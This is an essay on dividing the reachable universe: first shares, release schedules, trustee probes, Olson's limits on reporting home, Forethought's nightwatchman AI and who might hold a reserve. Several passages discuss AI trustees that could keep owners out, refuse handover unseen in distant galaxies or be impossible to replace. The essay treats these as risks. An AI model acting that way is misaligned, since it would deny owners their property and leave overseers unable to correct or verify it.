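People who care little about the distant future will support a reserve only if the first share gives them something soon. The proposed first shares differ enormously in size. The solar system has one star, a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius has very roughly ten million, and a tenth of the stars within reach is 10²⁰ if the total is 10²¹, the low end of Ord's range.

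How much people need depends on whether they value every star equally or each further star less, and, if less, on how quickly the value of further stars falls. Under a square-root rule, a hundred times the resources bring ten times the value. The value of further stars falls faster on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the example of a rise from $100,000 to $200,000, which is worth as much on this scale as a rise from $100 million to $200 million.

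The last three columns of the table show what fraction of the whole reachable universe's value each first share would provide, assuming every star is equal to the Sun. In the logarithmic column, value is measured in tenfold steps up from the power humanity uses today. The Sun's output is 13.5 steps up and the output of 10²¹ Suns is 34.5, so the solar system alone provides 13.5 ÷ 34.5, or 39%, of the maximum.

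| First share | Stars for each of eight billion people | Value in proportion to stars | Value by square root | Value by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 1 eight-billionth | 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 39% |
| Everything within 1,000 light-years | 1 eight-hundredth | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 59% |
| 10% of reachable stars | 12.5 billion | 10% | 32% | 97% |

Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to make a small share worth much compared with the whole. Under the square-root rule, each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last, but the solar system is still worth almost nothing relative to the whole.

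Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use a similar contrast to argue for compromise. They imagine digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. If those minds received 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would consider the split 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. Ordinary people might consider it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for humans. The logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 88%, because reducing the human share to 0.01% removes only four of the 34.5 tenfold steps.

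A reserve could also separate these two groups in time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that people who want the greatest total well-being do not mind when or where it occurs. Such people could therefore have most of their influence over distant galaxies in the distant future, while a small first share near home satisfied everyone else.

This works less well if most people want as much as possible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers it reasonably likely that people will value resources in proportion to their amount, because once they have all they want for themselves, their remaining wants may be mainly ones that no amount can satisfy. But the essay also gives a reason not to divide the reserve into private holdings even then. Suppose a million people each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as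 much as some good they all want. Acting separately, each would spend everything on simulations. If they pooled their resources to fund the common good, each would get a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, and would be a thousand times better off than with the simulations.

### What the first share has to do

The first share has to meet people's needs for as long as the wait lasts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum guarantees, starting with the one they find easiest to defend. Everyone should have access to "at least a fantastically good life". Everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources. And present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, perhaps 10%, with broad ownership.

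Giving each person an equal part of the Sun's output would probably be enough for the first guarantee. Giving eight billion people a quadrillionth of everything each would require eight millionths of the total, which would include all the galaxies within about 330 million light-years. The last guarantee would need a first share as large as the 10% in the *AI 2040* supplement. But these are minimums for the final outcome, so a treaty could promise the larger amounts now and deliver them later from the reserve.

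A fast-growing population could outgrow the solar system. At today's power use per person, the Sun could support about 45 doublings of the present population. That would take 1,350 years at one doubling every 30 years, but digital minds that doubled every month would reach the limit in less than four years. A larger first share would hardly help. Ten million stars would allow only 23 more doublings, or 23 more months at that monthly rate, and nobody could reach most of those stars for centuries.

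The first share also has to satisfy anyone who could block the agreement. Suppose a government expects either to win everything or to stay as rich as it is today. On the logarithmic scale, it should take the solar system over that gamble if its chance of winning is below 39%. If it were offered half the solar system, that threshold would fall only to 38%, because halving a share removes 0.3 of a step.

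A government that was well ahead would want more. Forethought argues that even a country with an 80% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 80% share of the universe. On the logarithmic scale, the smallest guaranteed share it should accept is about one part in eight million, or some 2,500 galaxies. That minimum rises to 64% under the square-root rule, and to the full 80% if the country values every galaxy equally. The solar system alone would be too little in all three cases. A small first share can therefore persuade a confident leader only if it comes with a believable promise of a percentage of later releases.

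Only a small group may be able to block a deal. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, who suspects that the head of an AI company would try to take everything, thinks such a person would have to buy off far fewer people than own property today. If so, a first share that only had to satisfy the powerful could leave almost everyone out. Giving people shares because they can block a deal also encourages others to acquire that power before the next round.

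Finally, the first share must not let its owners dominate everyone else. Even the solar system is large enough to allow this if one party gets most of it. Bostrom and Shulman expect rivals to race to grow rather than attack one another at once, since whoever gets far enough ahead can easily coerce the others later. The discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* mentions a related argument that, if economies grow faster as they get bigger, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and refuses to trade would gain an increasing fraction of world output.

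That argument favours limiting each owner to well below half, because several owners could act together. With a limit of one-fifth, at least three would have to combine to hold more than half. The treaty would also have to divide the orbits near the Sun, because a country entitled to a fifth of the sunlight would get much less if someone else's collectors were in the way.

*Splitting the sun equally*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people could assign their part of the Sun's resources directly to projects they support, instead of having to sell it to whoever wants to build something. The post concedes that this gives up many of the advantages of a market. Direct assignment would make it harder for a few buyers to collect everyone's shares, though the managers of a very popular project could become as powerful as any owner.

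In the first thousand years, a tenth of the universe would be little more useful to its owners than a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years, because nothing they sent out could have travelled further. The larger grant would mainly give them claims they could use only later. Under the supplement's schedule, even if every later release went to other people, the first owners would still hold half of all released space until the year 1,000, and a third from then until the year 10,000.

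### How much each schedule loses

If each date in the supplement's schedule of tenths continues to be ten times as far off as the one before, the ninth share is released after a billion years and the tenth after ten billion.

The loss from cosmic expansion depends on the order of release. Suppose each share is a tenth of the original total, dark energy stays constant, and probes leave the solar system at the speed of light as soon as their destination has an owner. If the nearest regions come first, about 17% of all galaxies move out of reach before they are released, including all of the tenth share and about two-thirds of the ninth. If each share contains a tenth of the galaxies at every distance, the loss is about 10%, most of it from the last share. Releasing the furthest regions first would avoid the loss but leave the nearest stars unreleased for ten billion years.

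A simple repair is to release the last three shares with the seventh. The first seven fall due within ten million years, so the total loss would then be less than 0.2%. However, if each release is a tenth of what remains instead of a tenth of the original, the process never ends. After the tenth round, about 35% of the original total, less whatever had moved out of reach, would still be unassigned.

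The LessWrong reply gives no timetable for its 1,000-light-year shells. To test some, suppose that people assign the shells one at a time, starting with the nearest, and keep the same assumptions about probes and dark energy. Suppose also that galaxies are evenly spread and that each shell keeps its place on today's map as space expands. A probe leaving the solar system at time t can then reach a shell at distance D only if:

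D + d(t) < 16.5 billion light-years

Here d(t) is the distance on today's map that light covers between now and time t. At one shell per century, the edge of assigned space moves outwards ten light-years a year. It meets the shrinking limit after 1.5 billion years, about 15.1 billion light-years from Earth, and 24% of the galaxies lie beyond that distance.

| One new shell every | Release ends after (light-speed probes) | Share lost (light-speed probes) | Share lost (probes at a tenth of light speed) |
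|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 16 million years | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Decade | 160 million years | 3% | 0.3% |
| Century | 1.5 billion years | 24% | 3% |
| Millennium | 9.4 billion years | 81% | 24% |

Slower probes lose a smaller proportion because they could never have reached most of the shells, so there are fewer to wait for. At one shell per millennium, they could still get to only about 15 million galaxies, compared with nearly four billion for light-speed probes.

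These losses depend heavily on the assumption that every probe starts from the solar system. If new owners could launch from the outer edge of settled space, they would lose almost nothing. Settlers moving outwards at light speed would never catch up with a boundary that opened by ten light-years a year, and at one shell per millennium they would only just keep pace with it. But the early owners would then control the launch sites, and a newcomer who won a distant shell might need their permission to get there. A slower schedule would increase that dependence.

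People could also make the shells thicker as they went. If each round doubled the distance to the boundary, 24 rounds after the first share would cover everything. At one round per century, this would take 2,400 years and lose less than one part in two million. But the last round would contain seven-eighths of reachable space, and people would have no later round in which to correct mistakes made in it.

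Shells of equal thickness have a more practical problem. A galaxy 100,000 light-years across would span a hundred of them, so releasing one shell per century would take ten thousand years to give all its stars owners. Most of the shells between the Milky Way and Andromeda contain hardly any stars. Releasing whole galaxies or clusters would avoid both split galaxies and nearly empty shells.

### What should trigger a release

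A date is the easiest trigger to apply. No one has to judge whether it has arrived, and a settlement 500 light-years away can follow it without waiting for a message. But the date stays the same whatever people have learned by then. A century might pass with no progress in ethics, or AIs might do more thinking in the first week of that century than humans had done in all of history.

Forethought suggests measuring a law's life by the amount of computation performed, which would deal with that difference in speed, but the threshold would be very hard to set. By Bostrom's figures, a thousand years of thought by eight billion people takes about 2.5 × 10³⁷ operations, which computers powered by a single star could do in 25 millionths of a second.

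Most of that computing might also have nothing to do with reflection. Anyone who wanted an early release could run pointless programs to reach the threshold, so inspectors would have to check what private computers were doing. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that could do this without exposing secrets, because it would examine everything, report only whether the rules were broken, and then discard its memories. It might also be able to measure computation, but it would still have to tell serious moral inquiry from an imitation.

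Making the release depend on an event could tie it more closely to its purpose. The reserve might open when people had agreed on rules for digital minds, or when the owners of the first share were using half of its energy. Energy use is easy to measure, but this condition would give the owners a reason to waste energy. If the first share were the solar system and power use doubled every year, they would reach half in about 44 years. With the condition about digital minds, someone would have to decide whether an agreement was good enough. Bostrom and Shulman think rival powers might jointly build an AI to enforce agreements that depend on judgement, but each would need to be able to find any flaw the other had hidden in it.

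A vote can take account of anything the voters know. Its weakness is that voters can reconsider a refusal but may be unable to undo a release. If people voted every year and had a 1% chance each time of approving a release by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake within a century would be 63%. Requiring two votes several decades apart would reduce the danger. A high threshold would help too, but Forethought points out that if the rules on its probes are too hard to change, people cannot act on moral progress, and if they are too easy to change, rogue actors can alter them for their own ends.

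Voting would become less fair as settlers spread farther from Earth. News of a ballot on Earth would take a thousand years to reach a settler at the edge of a 1,000-light-year first share, and the reply would take another thousand. If one shell were released each century, twenty rounds of voting would be over before that settler's vote arrived. Distant settlers would have to appoint delegates near Earth or leave standing instructions. Existing owners might also vote to keep the reserve closed, because releasing more galaxies would lower the price of their own.

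Fixed dates could limit the damage from a badly designed vote. A treaty might forbid any release in the first century, allow one by vote after that, and open the reserve automatically after a million years. This would prevent an impatient majority from opening the reserve at once or a stubborn minority from keeping it closed forever. People would still need to agree in advance on how to divide the reserve, because otherwise the automatic opening would start a race to claim it.

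### Who could claim a share in later rounds

Giving every person an equal share in each round would reward people for copying themselves. A person with an equal part of the Sun's output could make enough copies to outnumber everyone else now alive, using less than a hundred-thousandth of that energy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may be able to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, so the copies would not have to be naturally loyal. They conclude that society will have to regulate such mass production or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

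Even a guarantee of a quadrillionth each would fail if it applied to everyone who might ever exist, because it could cover at most a quadrillion claimants. One person's share of the Sun's output could power about that many.

Shulman and Bostrom propose judging any restriction by whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many they made. The paper suggests several rules that might then be fair to digital minds as well:

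- **Shared votes.** Someone who makes copies has to divide their voting power with them. The same could apply to claims on space, and copying would then gain them nothing.
- **A bond.** Anyone who creates a mind first sets aside enough money to meet its needs.
- **Quotas.** A public authority limits how many new minds each person may create.

Requiring people to share their claims with their copies is the most direct answer to copying, but it doesn't cover other new minds. Someone could ask an AI to design a stranger who happened to agree with them about everything. To cover such minds, creators would have to share their claims with every mind they made. If the rule applied to ordinary children too, a person's share in a round a thousand years from now would depend mostly on how many descendants their ancestors had. If the rule exempted children, the law would treat similar minds differently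 depending on whether they began in a womb or a computer.

Shulman and Bostrom hold that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. But in their later paper they say equal status does not always require equal treatment. For instance, the law might limit the political power of illegal copies to remove the reason for making them. That may be necessary, but it would penalize the copies for a crime their creator committed.

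A bond would protect new minds from poverty but would not stop a rich person from buying votes. Quotas would stop this only if inspectors could find hidden computers, and the authority that set the quotas would in effect choose the future electorate. *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a forum discussion about societies of "ems", or digital copies of human minds, gives a reason to doubt that one vote for each copy could last. Rich people would want many copies, so the law would have to either limit their number or leave a huge majority of copies without votes.

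A treaty could avoid all this by fixing the list of claimants on the day it was signed, but that would exclude beings created later. If it set aside a fixed part of the reserve for all newcomers to share, mass copying could dilute the newcomers' shares but not the original claims. People would still have to decide the size of that part before they knew how many newcomers deserved a share.

Early owners could distort later rounds without copying anyone. Suppose someone owns 30% of a first share that amounts to a tenth of the universe. If later rounds are auctions and people pay with what they already own, this owner could buy about 30% of each release and end up with about 30% of the universe. The reserve would then have delayed the original division without changing its proportions. If every later release went in equal parts to billions of people, the same owner would end up with about 3%.

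An auction could avoid this by giving everyone the same number of bidding credits in each round and banning people from selling them. People could then choose the galaxies they wanted without the richest winning them all, but a rich owner could still secretly pay others to bid for them. Organisers could also subtract what people already own from what they can win, or limit how much anyone can own in total. Owners would respond by putting galaxies in the names of relatives, companies or loyal AIs. The limits would work only if someone kept a reliable register of who really controlled each region, including regions so distant that the latest news from them was thousands of years old.

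## Sending probes under trust before anyone owns the destinations

Under the release schedules above, galaxies move out of reach because every probe stays at home until its destination has an owner. A treaty could instead allow trustee probes to leave early and secure distant regions for whoever eventually receives them. The probes would not own these regions, and would hold them until instructions on ownership and use were transmitted later.

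Armstrong and Sandberg similarly suggested in 2013 that a civilisation might cover most of the universe with "police probes" even if it had no use for the universe, because the best way to stop a breakaway group from settling somewhere is to get there first. The probes could stay in place unobtrusively, perhaps indefinitely.

### What the launches would take

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation begins with taking Mercury apart. A square kilometre of solar panels on its surface powers the first mines. The mined material is made into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that each batch of collectors takes five years to make and put in place. On these assumptions, taking the whole planet apart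 takes about 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

The six-hour figure comes from the design of theirs that uses the most energy. To stop, a 30-gram replicator travelling at 80% of the speed of light needs a fusion rocket of nearly 14 tons, which they round up to 15. The design sends two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within range, in case dust destroys one. Fixed electromagnetic guns launch the probes and waste half the energy.

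Energy needed = 1.52 billion probes × 9 × 10²⁰ joules ÷ ½ ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁰ joules

Usable power = ⅓ × 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts

Time = energy ÷ power ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours

Their other designs take less time, but the answer depends enormously on the weight of the replicator:

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probes launched | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-ton replicator |
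|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Matter and antimatter | 99% | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which suits only the most distant galaxies.

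Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes would have to leave for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. But the number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, each of the furthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes by the same formula.

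Dust is also much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so it may not be feasible to launch everything from the Sun. One proposal is to add a few staging points several thousand light-years outside our galaxy. This would hardly delay the project, but a treaty that confined everyone to the solar system would need an exception for the staging points, and whoever ran them would control the route out of the galaxy.

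### From launch to handover

Before a trustee probe leaves, its designers have to give it rules to follow while it waits, a way to recognise genuine instructions, and a default in case none arrive. These need not add much mass, but for a probe travelling at 80% of light speed, each extra gram that has to stop at the destination adds about 450 kilograms at launch.

The probe brakes on arrival and starts building. Armstrong and Sandberg think it could take control of the rest of the galaxy by surrounding one star with collectors, or by putting smaller collectors in perhaps a dozen systems, and then sending copies to all the other stars at once. Nearly every star within reach would have a probe after two or three generations of copying at most.

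Sending a probe to every galaxy directly from home helps with security because it keeps the number of generations small. If probes instead hopped from star to star across the universe, their rules would pass through a very long line of copies, and errors or changes of purpose could build up. The copies in each galaxy watch for unauthorised craft and stop anyone who tries to build. Whether they could defeat a determined latecomer depends on how much easier it is to defend a star system than to attack one.

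While it waits, the trustee has to conserve what it guards. It could run on the light of one star and leave a hundred billion others alone. It might be able to save fuel by taking stars apart and storing their hydrogen, but that would destroy planets that later people might want to keep, including any with life on them. A trustee that follows its purpose should therefore accept some wasted fuel until someone tells it what to do.

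### How late an instruction can be

A decision can travel to the probes at the speed of light and, like a departing craft on Ord's figures, loses about one light-year of reach for each year of delay. Suppose the probes travel at almost the speed of light and the instruction leaves T years after them. It can then reach:

16.5 billion light-years − T light-years

The instruction therefore reaches all but an outer layer about T light-years thick. If people take a thousand years to decide, that layer contains one in every 5.5 million reachable galaxies. Probes sent there would arrive safely but never receive the decision, so they would have to follow the default chosen at launch. That default would be the final decision about how to use those galaxies.

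Launching probes this fast early does not bring any more galaxies under the eventual decision, because waiting the same T years before launching would lose the same layer. Launching early helps only with slower probes, which a radio or laser signal can overtake. A probe that averages 99% of the speed of light can reach only 99% as far as light can, so an instruction sent up to 165 million years after launch would still get to every galaxy that such probes ever reach. At 80%, the instruction could be sent more than three billion years after launch. At either speed, a million-year long reflection would put no galaxy out of the instruction's reach, whereas keeping the probes at home for that long would lose 0.018% of the galaxies.

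The signal would overtake many probes before they reached the destinations they were sent to guard. If it is sent T years after launch, it catches a probe travelling at 80% of light speed at a distance of 4T light-years. After a century of deliberation, only probes bound for destinations within 400 light-years would arrive before the decision reached them. After a million years, a probe in Andromeda would have to wait about 375,000 years for its instructions, but a probe bound for a galaxy six million light-years away would receive them in flight.

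But a probe might not be able to receive a message in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine the probe packed into a cross-section of one square centimetre to reduce the chance of a collision, which leaves little room for an antenna. If so, it would have to receive the message after landing. For a galaxy 100 million light-years away, the message would have to leave home at least 25 million years after the probe did. Trustees in nearer galaxies could store the message and repeat it, so the sender would not have to transmit for as long, but each relay would be another place where someone could alter it.

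The probes would also need a rule for whose instructions to follow, which depends on who has charge of the reserve. Anyone who stole or forged the credentials could redirect a whole fleet with one message. Requiring several independent approvals would make this harder, but if one of the approvers were lost, the probes could be left waiting for ever.

Once the trustee has a valid decision, it can prepare the region for its owners, who might not have to travel there. If data were enough to recreate a mind, the owners' data could arrive by signal or be stored on the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that describing the connections in a human brain takes about 100 terabytes. At the storage density of DNA, a gram could hold the data for about a million people.

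The last step, handing the property over to its owners, is the hardest to guarantee, because a trustee strong enough to keep everyone else out could also keep the owners out. Owners can take a human trustee to court for refusing, but nobody at home could do anything useful about a trustee that refused in another galaxy, and in most cases they would never know that it had.

### Galaxies that can never report home

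Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, worked out how much contact a spreading civilisation could have with its home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light can still cover, 16.6 billion light-years on his figures, as a budget. While a craft travels a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light, light could have gone R ÷ v. Each message between the new settlement and home then uses up another R. If exactly n messages are possible, starting with one from the settlement:

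R ÷ v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

The share of the final volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + vn)³. For a single report (n = 1), the share falls to one half when v is about 0.26. At any higher expansion speed, most of the settled volume can never signal home.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Volume that can never report home | Volume that can report and receive a reply |
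|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 6% |
| 99% | 87% | 4% |

Slower expansion would increase the share of settled galaxies that can report, but only because fewer distant galaxies would ever be settled. It would not bring more galaxies under supervision, since probes can report from up to 7.4 billion light-years away at 80% of the speed of light, but only 1.5 billion at 10%. If people wanted every trustee to be able to report at least once, they would do better to send fast probes and stop at the maximum reporting distance, though at 80% of light speed they would give up 83% of the volume they could otherwise have settled.

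Even within the limit, supervision would be extremely slow. Olson calculates that the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before expansion cut them off. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. If a trustee there started misusing its region, the news would take 230 million years to reach us, and any reply would take even longer.

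Orders can therefore reach almost every probe, but most probes cannot send back evidence that they have obeyed, so the holder has to be confident in them before launch. Trustees could watch their neighbours even where none of them could send a signal home, but they would need authority to act on what they saw without asking permission.

Olson also considers why anyone would settle places that can never send anything back. A superintelligence that cared only about what happened near its home would gain nothing from such places and would presumably not settle them. But people often care about descendants they will never meet, and could care about distant settlements in the same way, though they would have to trust whatever they had put on the probe.

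### Forethought's nightwatchman

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, published on 26 August 2026, is one way to supply that trust. Each probe would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short universal code wherever the probe settled. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts.

Forethought thinks enforcement has to be local because distance makes punishment useless. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message from Andromeda takes ten million times as long. Those who control neighbouring galaxies might also prefer to spend resources on their own defences rather than on a war to restore someone else's property.

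The code would prohibit three kinds of harm. Settlers could race to seize resources and waste much of them on faster probes. They could cause astronomical amounts of suffering in a region nobody else could invade. Or they could set off a disaster that destroyed everyone else too. The main example of such a disaster is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that people could ever trigger it deliberately.

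To prevent these harms, the nightwatchman would have to remain more powerful than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth, check any new superintelligence, and inspect how people used their computers. Every departing probe would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and follow rules against racing.

A nightwatchman could also enforce agreements between galaxies. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to run a project for someone in Andromeda in return for a project there. If the partner cheats from the start, the person on Earth would keep their side of the bargain for over two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in each galaxy could check both sides directly. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that the nightwatchman might collect taxes for public goods.

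Legitimate authorities could send updates, for example after everyone had voted for a new prohibition or someone had found a new way to destroy the universe. But a warning cannot travel faster than vacuum decay, so updates would help against such dangers only if someone discovered and reported them before anyone set one off. Forethought expects people to learn most of the relevant physics before they leave the solar system, and accepts that distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages.

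A nightwatchman, which polices people who already live in a region, could also serve as the trustee of an unsettled one, keeping people out until a decision is made. Using the same machine for both jobs would avoid installing a new enforcer at the handover, but the owners would then never be able to remove the machine that had held their property.

### The price of an unchallengeable guard

Forethought's first objection to its own proposal is that sending out the nightwatchmen is itself a form of lock-in, because people could not easily replace a bad code once its enforcers were the strongest power in every settled system. The essay argues that this may be close to the least lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe, since the code would leave settlers to govern themselves in most matters. That is plausible only if the code stays short. Rules on contracts, taxes and racing would already require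 the nightwatchmen to make many disputed judgements.

Another danger is that if all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every settlement. Using different designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, using a single design gives a 1% chance of failure everywhere. Using ten independent designs, each for a tenth of the settlements, makes failure everywhere almost impossible but gives a 9.6% chance that at least one design fails.

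Whether one design or ten is better depends on the harm a failure could cause. If a failure allowed only local tyranny, using ten designs would confine it to part of the universe, and the average loss would be the same as with one. If a failure allowed vacuum decay, one faulty design could be enough to destroy the rest, so using ten would be worse.

The nightwatchman also needs almost perfect reliability, which Forethought defines as an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future. If there were 10²¹ settled star systems, the low end of Ord's estimate for the reachable universe, each would need a lifetime chance of failure far below one in 10²¹. No programme of trials could demonstrate that, because even a billion successful tests would show only that the failure rate was unlikely to exceed about three in a billion.

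The essay expresses hope for backups, error correction and software with mathematical proofs of correctness. Proofs can rule out far more failures than tests can, but they show only that a program meets its specification. The specification could still be wrong, and the hardware could still behave in ways the proof did not cover. Near-perfection is needed only for disasters that spread, and the essay says that surveillance could be looser for minor offences such as avoiding taxes.

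Even so, Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial facility in its star system, which some people would regard as incompatible with freedom or privacy. It suggests the machines could switch themselves off once all reachable systems were settled and the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. Disasters could then no longer spread between them, and most of the people who ever live might live after that. But nothing would stop an isolated region from creating suffering on a huge scale.

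Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea if designers could not guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It also opposes sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that arrived late. Slow probes that cannot copy themselves could be exempt.

A reader replying to Forethought recommends more practice before anyone leaves the solar system. People could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat the process. The Sun's output is enough for about 13 such increases. The trials could not prove that a nightwatchman was reliable enough, but they might expose bad rules while people were still close enough to change them.

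### Stone's case for staying at home

Jordan Stone, whose catalogue of possible disasters Forethought cites, would ban interstellar travel until people had worked out how to govern such dangers. Settling many star systems protects a civilisation from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but each independent settlement is another place where someone could start a disaster that spreads. If each of 100 billion star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting off vacuum decay, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10% in the first century and 63% over ten centuries.

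Stone would allow settlers to leave only under a system of government that could travel with them, resist every attempt to overthrow or avoid it, identify every route to catastrophe, and detect and stop anyone following one. It would also have to deal with alien civilisations. Stone concedes that this comes close to describing a god. The nightwatchman would have most of these powers, but nobody can be sure of having identified every route to catastrophe, and Stone suspects that the catalogue contains fewer than half of them. If the conditions are applied strictly, the ban on departure might therefore never end.

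The argument also depends on the danger staying constant. If the chance in the example halved every century, perhaps because enforcement improved, the total chance of disaster over all future time would be about 18%. If vacuum decay and the other spreading disasters are physically impossible, more settlements do not add to the risk in this way. Stone is unsure whether they are possible too, and says in later work that the estimated chance varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

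Trustee probes avoid part of the problem, because a region without settlers has nobody to start an experiment or a war. Stone's later work considers sending machines to other stars without independent settlers for this reason. But each trustee would still be a very capable AI with access to a galaxy's resources, and Stone counts superintelligence among the things that could destroy a civilisation of any size.

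Forethought and Stone would both keep the probes at home for now. If cosmic expansion were the only reason not to wait, the choice would be easy, because even a one-in-5,500 chance of the fleet ruining everything would cancel out what early trustees could save over a million years. The better reason to send trustees early is that a ban might fail and someone else might reach the destinations first.

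A ban on launching probes would be hard to enforce once people had divided the solar system. Someone with an equal share of the Sun's output could collect enough energy in two and a half days to send a pair of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes to another galaxy. Inspectors would have to catch every such launch for as long as the ban lasted.

One compromise is to build a fast fleet of trustees but launch it only if somebody broke the ban. If a fugitive left at 80% of the speed of light and the fleet followed ten years later at 99%, it would overtake the fugitive about 42 light-years from home. If the pursuers sent a probe to every galaxy within range, they would not need to know where the fugitive was going. But they could not catch a fugitive who also travelled at 99%.

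## Who would hold the reserve

Before a fleet of trustees could pursue anyone, the holder of the reserve would have to decide that a launch had broken the ban. The holder would also have to tell the fleet, perhaps centuries later, what to do with the galaxies it had secured. The proposals for a reserve hardly discuss who the holder should be. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, for example, doesn't name anyone to run its later rounds.

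Nobody has drafted a full charter for a holder. The table gives the terms each kind of holder would most naturally have, though a real charter could combine them.

| Holder | Who can open the reserve | Who can sue or veto | How the mandate changes | If the holder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one, under a bare ban | Nobody lawfully, though any state can leave the treaty | States can only ask for talks | A new treaty among willing states | Nobody stops a breach |
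| An authority open to every state | A large majority of members | Members can sue, and a large enough minority can block | A large majority of members | Members stop obeying it and act alone |
| A consortium of leading powers | All its members together | Each member has a veto, and outsiders have nothing | All its members together | The members race, or the strongest takes over |
| A trust for future people | The trustees, on terms set by the founders | A guardian sues on behalf of future people | A court approves changes | The court appoints new trustees |
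| An AI with a fixed mandate | The AI, once it judges that the conditions hold | Nobody, unless the designers provide for it | Never, or through whoever has the keys | Perhaps nobody can replace it |

### A ban with no holder

The Outer Space Treaty appoints no one to hold space in reserve. LegaCarta's short guide, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, notes that the treaty has no enforcement provisions, only a consultation procedure.

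Governments can loosen such a ban by reinterpreting it, as the United States did with its 2015 law on space mining. Cowing (2026), in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*, asks what the American proclamation of November 2026 adds to what treaties had already covered for decades. It may add very little, but the American government is in practice the main judge of what its obligations allow.

A bare ban has no holder for anyone to bribe or overthrow, and it costs nothing to run. That makes it a reasonable arrangement while nobody can reach the stars, but it would offer no protection once someone had a probe ready to launch.

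### The Moon Agreement

Diplomats have already tried to create a reserve whose holder would be appointed later. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Companies can argue that the Outer Space Treaty binds only states, but Article 11 bars any state, organisation or person from owning the Moon's surface, the ground beneath it or resources "in place". Building a base gives no one title to the site. Countries may still explore and use the Moon. The agreement sets no rules for commercial mining, but its parties promise to establish an international regime "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

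Under the article, that regime's aims are to develop the resources safely, manage them rationally, widen the opportunities to use them and share the benefits equitably. Developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon would get special consideration.

No one has clear authority to declare that mining is about to become feasible. A review conference can consider how to carry out the promise, but only if one-third of the parties request the conference and a majority agree. The agreement also does not expressly forbid mining before the regime exists. Since it bans ownership only of resources "in place", a company could argue that it owns any ore it has dug up.

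The parties have better ways to check on one another than they would under a bare ban. Any party may inspect another's stations after giving reasonable notice and may, without the other side's consent, ask the UN Secretary-General to help resolve a dispute. But no court can impose a ruling, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and any party can leave on a year's notice.

Few states have joined the Moon Agreement. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, records that it came into force in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it. By January 2018 it had 18 parties, none of which launched its own astronauts or planned to. The United Nations (2019) gave the same total a year later. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. Colombia seems to have joined two months later, since the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States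 on the moon* records a declaration it made on 21 March 2024. That would bring the total back to 18. In the declaration, Colombia reaffirms its claim to part of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites stay over one spot.

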